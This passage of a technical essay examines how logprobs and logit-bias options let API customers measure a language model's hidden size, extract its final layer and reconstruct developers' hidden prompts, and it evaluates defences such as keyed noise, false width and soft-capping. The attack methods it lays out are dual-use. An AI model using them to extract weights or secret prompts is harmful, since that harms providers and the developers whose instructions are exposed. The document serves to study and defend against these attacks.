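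These calculations treat the hidden tokens as independent of the listed ones, which ignores the softmax bottleneck. In the four-token model, a customer who knows W can calculate h₁ from the difference between the two listed logprobs, then h₂ from the requirement that all the probabilities add up to 1. She can then calculate the whole output, so the remaining distance is zero. On a full-size model she would need about d logprobs to do this, so a list of 20 would still leave nearly all of the hidden vector undetermined.

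### Allowing only token bans

Carlini and colleagues proposed replacing logit bias with a block-list, which would let customers forbid tokens but not promote them, and wrote that this would still prevent their attack. In a footnote to their 2026 paper, Finlayson and colleagues point out that bans alone reveal the ranking of the tokens. The customer asks for the most likely token, bans it, and asks again with the same prompt, repeating until no tokens are left. For the four-token model with h = (1, 2), this returns tokens 3, 2, 1 and 4, in that order.

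Each call reveals one more position, so a list of 2,481 tokens takes 2,481 calls and costs about one cent. With complete rankings from several thousand prompts, the customer can also measure the hidden size and approximate the output subspace. The linear and ellipse tests do not work because they need the distances between logits, and a ranking gives only their order.

The number of tokens a customer can block matters more than the ban on positive biases. If OpenAI's limit of 300 biased tokens per call also applied to blocked tokens, a customer could see only the top 301 tokens, too few to tell the two versions of Olmo apart.

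A block-list would make the attack easier if banned tokens disappeared from the list of logprobs and other tokens replaced them. Suppose the four-token model's API returns the top two logprobs. If the customer bans token 2, the API returns token 3 at −0.170 and token 1 at −2.170. The difference of 2 is also the true gap between their logits, so subtracting it from token 3's original logprob of −0.440 gives token 1's original logprob, −2.440. By leaving the top token unbanned as a reference, the customer could read the logprobs of 19 new tokens per call from a list of 20, compared with 4 in early 2024. Carlini and colleagues' claim therefore holds only if the provider calculates the logprobs before applying the bans, and even then only a short block-list hides the ranking.

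### Limiting the number of calls

An ordinary rate limit only slows the customer down. At 10,000 calls per minute, for example, she could make the 4.2 million calls in the table's first row in seven hours and the 62 million in the second row in a little over four days.

Carlini and colleagues consider limiting the number of calls with logit bias per prompt. With a limit of 819 calls and five logprobs per call, a caller could read at most 4,095 biased tokens per prompt, too few to detect a hidden size of 4,096. The caller could not combine tokens from slightly different prompts, because each prompt has its own hidden vector. This is the only restriction in the table that blocks every measurement while keeping both logit bias and logprobs available.

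A limit on the number of calls per prompt is difficult to implement. The provider has to choose a limit that does not depend on the true hidden size, or the limit would reveal that size. A customer could also divide the calls for one prompt among many accounts, so the provider would need a record of every customer's prompts, which creates a privacy problem. Carlini and colleagues also mention watching for suspicious usage, but note that attackers have often defeated such systems in other settings.

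### A leak through rounding

An API that restricts what it returns may still leak information through its arithmetic. Chen and Gong studied an API that accepts logit biases and returns only the chosen token. In exact arithmetic, the chosen tokens would reveal the differences between logits but not the constant that all the logits share. Chen and Gong found that rounding when the bias is added reveals this constant too, so a customer can recover the original logits.

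Chen and Gong proved that at most 52 calls are needed to recover the logits of two tokens exactly. The proof requires that the logits stay the same from call to call, that the model always chooses the highest-scoring token, and that the software adds the bias in 32-bit arithmetic. The customer also has to know roughly what range the logits lie in. Chen and Gong tested the method on 11 public models from seven families. They also ran an adaptive version through vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, three widely used programs for running models, and it succeeded on all 128 test inputs in each. The programs and models are all open, so the results do not show whether any commercial API leaks logits this way.

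The leak adds one number to each output, a modest gain for identification. In the four-token model, it would let outsiders test the rule ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ = ℓ₃, which they cannot do with logprobs alone. For Olmo 3 8B, it would add one rule to the 96,255 that logprobs already must satisfy. It would also let a customer tell apart two models that always give identical probabilities but have different logits. Providers can easily prevent the leak by subtracting the largest logit from all the others before they add the bias. In Chen and Gong's controlled tests, this removed every difference they had observed and did not change which tokens the model chose.

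### Whether to close these channels

The two groups that discovered the output subspace in 2024 disagreed about what providers should do. Finlayson and colleagues describe the subspace as a feature that providers may want to keep, because customers can use it to check for unannounced changes and unlicensed copies. They argue that knowing the hidden size would not help a competitor build a better model, and see no need for providers to change their APIs.

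Carlini and colleagues treat extracting the final layer as a vulnerability and, as is usual for one, warned the providers privately before publishing. Most of them worked at Google DeepMind, and one at OpenAI. They worry less about the final layer than about what later work might extract, since nobody had taken precise information from a deployed model of this kind before. They leave open whether such attacks are a greater threat than distillation, in which a competitor trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one.

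Experiments by Nie and colleagues suggest that distillation is the greater threat and that hiding logits does little to stop it. After fine-tuning raised their Qwen3 model's score on the mathematics problems from 4.0% to 44.6%, they tried to pass this improvement on to a copy of the original model. Training the copy on top-k scores for mathematics prompts recovered 12% of the improvement, and training it on complete logits recovered 56%. Training it on the fine-tuned model's written answers, which every API has to return, recovered 96%.

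On the final layer alone, Finlayson and colleagues seem to have the better argument, since neither group has identified anyone who would be harmed by its disclosure. Closing the channel makes auditing harder, but only to a limited extent. A customer with 20 logprobs can still notice that a model has changed, as Chauvin and colleagues did, but she would need thousands to trace an output to a particular final layer or to tell a new hidden prompt from full fine-tuning. OpenAI's customers could still pay for the slow search if logit bias works on the model they use.

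### What logprobs reveal about the prompt

The strongest reason for withholding logprobs is that a set large enough to identify the model also contains nearly all the information in its hidden vector, which summarises the text the model has processed. Neither group emphasised this in 2024.

Nazir and colleagues compared their program for reconstructing hidden prompts with an earlier method that uses only the text of the model's answers. The table gives the share of prompts to Llama 2 Chat that each method recovered exactly.

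| Hidden prompts | Logprobs of 64 tokens | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions from the training collection | 51% | 21% |
| Requests to write code | 60% | 17% |
| Conversations with an assistant | 13% | 1% |

Withholding logprobs would therefore have protected many, but not all, of these prompts. The method worked less well on the newer Llama 3 Instruct, where it recovered 33%, 22% and 5% with logprobs from 32 tokens. Nazir and colleagues suspect that this is because the model had more extensive safety training.

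Attacking a commercial model in this way would be expensive at first. The program learned from 2 million prompts with 16 tokens of output each. Collecting that much data from a model with a hidden size of 4,096 would cost about $160,000 with the early 2024 method, or $2.4 million with the search that needs no logprobs. Nazir and colleagues propose a way to adapt a trained program to another model without retraining it, which would avoid most of this cost. After that, attacking each prompt would cost about $5, even with the slow search.

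The people most at risk are developers who build products on someone else's model and add secret instructions to every request. An attacker can query such a product as often as she likes, and each request will include the same instructions. To attack another user's private conversation, she would need logprobs that someone had already saved, because she can't send new requests that include that conversation.

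Fedzechkina and colleagues found that much shorter lists of logits can reveal things about an image that nobody asked about. They showed images to three open models and asked for one-word answers to questions such as whether there was a blue sphere. They then trained simple classifiers to predict other facts about the image from the logits for that answer. The logits of "Yes" and "No" revealed mainly whatever affected the answer, such as how blurred the image was. With more logits, the classifiers could reliably predict the sphere's size and material, and to some extent the properties of other objects.

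The classifiers chose among a few possible values, such as metal or rubber, which is much easier than reconstructing a prompt. The leak also matters only if the person who sees the logits has not seen the image. A customer who uploads her own photograph learns nothing new about it, but a service that answers yes-or-no questions about other people's photographs would reveal more than its answers if it also returned the logits.

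The same problem affects the proposal to use saved logprobs as evidence in court. A user who gives a third party enough logprobs to prove which model wrote an answer also reveals much of what she asked. Auditors who write their own test prompts do not face this risk. A provider could therefore return complete outputs only for requests that contain no hidden instructions from the provider or a developer. The auditor would then already know the full prompt, but could still use the outputs to measure the model's hidden size and map its output subspace.

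## Hiding the signature by changing the model or its outputs

A provider can keep every API option and still hinder these measurements by altering the numbers it returns or by building a model whose outputs do not lie in a small subspace. Some of these defences also make it harder for the provider to prove which model produced an output.

### How noise blurs the drop

Without noise, the singular values of a matrix of outputs fall almost to zero after the dth. If the provider adds a random number to each logit, the outputs also spread in directions that W cannot produce, which raises the later singular values. By a theorem of Hermann Weyl, no singular value can change by more than the largest singular value of the noise. The three outputs of the four-token model had singular values of 2.95, 1.02 and 0. If the noise's largest singular value is 0.01, the second value is still at least 1.01 and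 the third at most 0.01, so the drop remains obvious. Once the noise's largest singular value reaches 0.51, the theorem no longer guarantees any gap.

The noise's singular values grow with the size of the matrix. For a matrix of 10,000 outputs over 32,000 tokens, independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 has singular values from about 79 to 279, which can hide the weaker directions that come from the model.

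If the noise is new in every call, a customer can repeat the prompt and average the answers. Averaging a hundred answers shrinks the noise tenfold. The provider therefore has to add the same noise whenever it receives the same prompt. It also has to let the noise affect the model's choice of token, because a customer who can set logit biases can recover the logits from those choices alone.

Carlini and colleagues simulated repeatable noise by adding it to the logits they had recovered from GPT-2, ada and babbage, then extracted the final layer again. They describe this as a measure of the trade-off between usefulness and security, but they report only the error in the extracted layer at each noise level, not how much usefulness a provider would lose.

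### Making a model look wider

Carlini and colleagues also propose adding false dimensions to a trained model. The provider adds columns to W that are perpendicular to the existing ones and appends a random number to the hidden vector for each new column. The new columns must be small enough to leave the model's predictions nearly unchanged, but large enough for their singular values to look like those of real dimensions.

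In the four-token model, the extra column could be 0.01 × (2, −1, 0, −1). If the random number is z, the logits for h = (1, 2) become 1 + 0.02z, 2 − 0.01z, 3 and −0.01z. The probabilities hardly change, but the outputs now deviate from the model's rule by 0.06z and vary in a third direction.

Carlini and colleagues used this method to extend GPT-2 Small from 768 to 1,024 dimensions, and the drop in its singular values moved accordingly. They do not report testing the method against someone who suspects it is being used.

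Such a person could expose it by repeating one prompt, if the random numbers change with each call. The real part of the output, Wh, stays the same, so the answers differ only in the false directions. For the widened GPT-2, 257 complete answers to one prompt would normally be enough to find all 256 false directions, which she could then remove from every other output.

On an API like OpenAI's in early 2024, changing the random numbers with each call would also spoil the disguise, because an output assembled from thousands of calls would generally lie outside even the 1,024-dimensional subspace. The provider would do better to compute the random numbers from the prompt with a secret key.

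### Noise from a secret key

*Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence based on keyed noise. The method borrows from text watermarks, which slightly raise the logits of secretly chosen tokens so that the model's owner can later recognise its text. One well-known watermark chooses these tokens using the last few tokens of the text. An attacker could defeat noise chosen this way by ending all her prompts with the same words, because every output would then contain the same noise, which adds at most one dimension.

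Boyle and colleagues instead compute the noise from the hidden vector using a pseudorandom function, a keyed calculation whose results look random to anyone without the key. The same hidden vector therefore always gets the same noise, and different hidden vectors get unrelated noise.

They first tried noise that keeps the tokens in their original order. For each output, they drew random numbers and sorted them to match the ranking of the logits. The sorted noise alone still revealed the hidden size, with a drop near 4,096 for the open model Mistral-7B. Finlayson and colleagues also found that rankings alone leak the hidden size.

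Their preferred defence replaces each logit ℓ with softplus(αℓ) and then adds keyed noise. The function softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ) barely changes large positive numbers and squeezes negative ones towards zero, and α is a random number between 1 and 4, drawn for each prompt. The table gives some of their results for Mistral-7B. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, and perplexity measures how improbable the generated text is under another model, Llama 3 8B. The distance from the original is the total variation distance.

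| Change to the logits | MMLU | Perplexity | Distance from the original | Withstood the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.78% | 3.40 | 0 | No |
| 1 added to a quarter of tokens | 54.61% | 3.73 | 0.18 | Yes |
| 2 added to half of tokens | 49.28% | 4.49 | 0.34 | Yes |
| Gaussian noise on a quarter of tokens | 55.28% | 3.58 | 0.14 | Yes |
| Softplus only | 57.78% | 3.26 | 0.48 | No |
| Softplus, then 1 added to a quarter | 56.67% | 3.35 | 0.50 | No |
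| Softplus, then Gaussian noise on a quarter | 56.55% | 3.37 | 0.50 | Yes |

The last defence lowers the MMLU score by only 1.2 points, but these tests probably understate the damage. A distance of 0.50 means the defence moves, on average, half the probability to different tokens. MMLU depends mainly on which answer scores highest. The researchers generated the text for the perplexity test at a temperature of 0.1, which multiplies the gaps between logits by ten and almost eliminates unlikely tokens.

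At ordinary temperatures, the effect could be severe. If one token has a logit of 10 and the other 31,999 have logits of −5, the first token's probability is 99%. Softplus with α = 1 raises the other logits to nearly zero, which lowers the first token's probability to 41%. The model would choose one of the unlikely tokens more than half the time. Customers who use logprobs to judge the model's confidence would also get misleading numbers.

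The researchers also tested simple additive noise on GPT-2, and it sometimes reduced quality much more. Perplexity rose from 19.34 to 20.59 when they added 1 to a quarter of the tokens, and to 31.63 when they added Gaussian noise to a quarter.

### Attacks by someone who knows the defence

Boyle and colleagues considered attackers who know how the defence works but lack the key. Softplus alone fails because such an attacker can invert it. When the researchers also added 1 to half of the tokens, an adapted inversion still gave an estimate of about 3,600, not far from the true 4,096. When they subtracted 1 instead, the attacker could work out the size of the shift from the most negative values and undo it. None of their attacks worked against softplus with Gaussian noise, but they designed all the attacks themselves and left stronger ones to future work.

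Their averaging test is weak evidence that keyed noise works. Noise drawn afresh for each repetition failed after about 40 repetitions, while keyed noise still worked after 50. But in the keyed case they averaged outputs from different prompts, which shrinks the real differences between outputs about as fast as it shrinks the noise. Very similar prompts would be a harder test, because their logits would be nearly equal while their noise would be unrelated.

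Ordinary hardware variation could also make the keyed noise easier to remove. A pseudorandom function gives a completely different result if its input changes by a single bit, and commercial APIs often compute slightly different hidden vectors for the same prompt. Repeating a prompt might then produce different noise each time, which the customer could average away. Boyle and colleagues mention computing the noise from the text of the prompt instead, which would avoid this problem.

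If noise is added without softplus, an attacker could collect enough outputs for even weak real directions to stand out. With a million outputs instead of 10,000, the real singular values would grow about tenfold, but the largest noise singular value would grow only from 279 to about 1,179. Softplus makes this harder because the outputs no longer lie in a d-dimensional subspace before the noise is added.

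### Changing the final layer

Carlini and colleagues suggest splitting the final layer in two. The first part would expand the hidden vector to t numbers, a nonlinear function would change each of them, and the second part would turn them into v logits. To remove the linear constraint completely, t has to be at least v. With Olmo 3 8B's vocabulary, the second part would then have more than 10 billion entries, compared with 411 million in the current final layer.

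A smaller t would take less computation and still conceal the hidden size. If Olmo used t = 8,192, its outputs would lie in a subspace of at most 8,192 dimensions, and a customer would probably measure 8,192 instead of the true hidden size, 4,096. The model would keep a linear signature, because 8,192 is far below the vocabulary size.

The mixture of softmaxes that Yang and colleagues proposed in 2017 computes several distributions from different hidden vectors and averages their probabilities. In the four-token model, averaging the distributions for h = (1, 2) and h = (1, 0) gives p₂ × p₄ = 0.044 but p₁² = 0.020, so the average breaks the rule that both distributions satisfy. But the model has to run the large final step several times for each token.

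Other proposals, designed to improve prediction rather than to hide the signature, apply a nonlinear function to the logits. *Sigsoftmax* (2018) replaces softmax with a function that adds no parameters and performed better in language-modelling tests. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities* (2019) lets the model learn the function. Applying the same increasing function to every logit doesn't change the order of the tokens, so the ranking signature remains intact.

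### Soft-capping in recent open models

Some models already use such a function, called final-logit soft-capping, which replaces each logit ℓ with s × tanh(ℓ/s) to keep it between −s and s. With s = 30, a logit of 3 becomes 2.99, while a logit of 20 becomes 17.5. With this cap, the four-token model's logits would deviate from their linear rule by only 0.002 for h = (1, 2), but by 1.8 for h = (10, 20).

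Google's Gemma 2 uses soft-capping, and abetlen (2024) added support for it to llama.cpp in *Add attention and final logit soft-capping, update scaling factor to Gemma2*. A third party's copy of the Gemma 4 configuration file on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, sets the cap at 30. The Hugging Face configuration for rnj-1, an Essential AI model with a hidden size of 4,096, sets the same cap.

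These models seem to be exceptions. Finlayson and colleagues write that virtually all widely used models end with normalisation and a linear layer, as do the models in their ellipse tests.

Soft-capping gives little protection. Anyone who sees the capped logits can reverse the cap exactly. An observer who sees only logprobs must first restore the capped logits, which requires the constant c for each output. If she knows W, she can try different values of c until the uncapped result falls in the output subspace. Even without knowing W, she can estimate the hidden size from full rankings.

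The cap also helps identify the model that Yang and Wu called "Gemma-2". Google's Gemma 2 is soft-capped, so its outputs should have kept adding dimensions to Gemma's subspace. The 3,000 outputs added only 2,052 dimensions, so the model was more likely Gemma 1.1.

### Byte-level models

A byte-level model reads and writes individual bytes, which have only 256 possible values, instead of tokens from a large vocabulary. If its hidden size is larger than its vocabulary and W has full rank, it can produce any set of logits. The outputs then satisfy no linear rules, every ranking is feasible, and counting dimensions gives the vocabulary size instead of the hidden size.

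Finlayson and colleagues cite ByT5, MegaByte and MambaByte as designs that perform well without a softmax bottleneck. They say that switching to such a design would fully prevent their attack, but consider it the most expensive defence because the provider has to train a new model. The switch could also fix some problems caused by dividing text into tokens.

### What the provider can still prove

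Finlayson and colleagues warn in their paper on the ellipse that changing a model's outputs or parameters erases its signature. But a provider that makes the change itself can often adjust the test, because it knows what it changed. The table covers the case where a provider has its own weights and a complete set of logprobs, but not the prompt.

| Defence | Can the provider still check the output? |
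|---|---|
| Random or keyed noise | Only approximately |
| False width | Yes, with the widened final layer |
| Soft-capping | Yes, after finding the constant c |
| Two final layers, with t below v | Yes, with the wider subspace |
| Mixture of softmaxes | Perhaps, by searching for several hidden vectors |
| Byte-level vocabulary | No |

Additive noise reduces precision but doesn't make every model look alike. With Gaussian noise on a quarter of Mistral-7B's tokens, the correct final layer would leave a typical residual of 0.5 per token, and a wrong layer would leave more. Because the residual averages over nearly 28,000 directions, the provider could probably detect an additional misfit of about 0.2 per token, enough to rule out most unrelated models but not a neighbouring checkpoint. The ranking test would fail completely, since the noise is thousands of times larger than the typical gap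 between neighbouring logits.

If the provider also has the prompt and the key, it can run the model again, regenerate the noise and subtract it. The keyed noise could then serve as an authentication code, because a forger without the key could not produce the right noise for a new prompt. Boyle and colleagues do not propose this use. If the noise depends on the hidden vector, the provider would have to reproduce that vector exactly, including its rounding errors.

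False width preserves more of the evidence. The widened GPT-2's outputs still satisfy more than 49,000 linear rules. The provider can solve for all 1,024 coordinates, discard the 256 random ones and check whether the rest lie on the original ellipsoid. However, an outsider who maps the widened subspace can also use it to recognise the model, so false width hides only the model's size.

With a byte-level model, the provider cannot use any of these signatures to identify itself as the source. Even the ellipse becomes a solid region when the vocabulary is smaller than the hidden size, because many points on the sphere of hidden vectors produce the same logits. Many other models could also produce an output inside that region, so the provider can only use it to rule out its own model when an output falls outside. To confirm that an output came from its model, the provider would need either the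 original prompt, so that it could run the model again, or an authentication code that it attached when it sent the answer.
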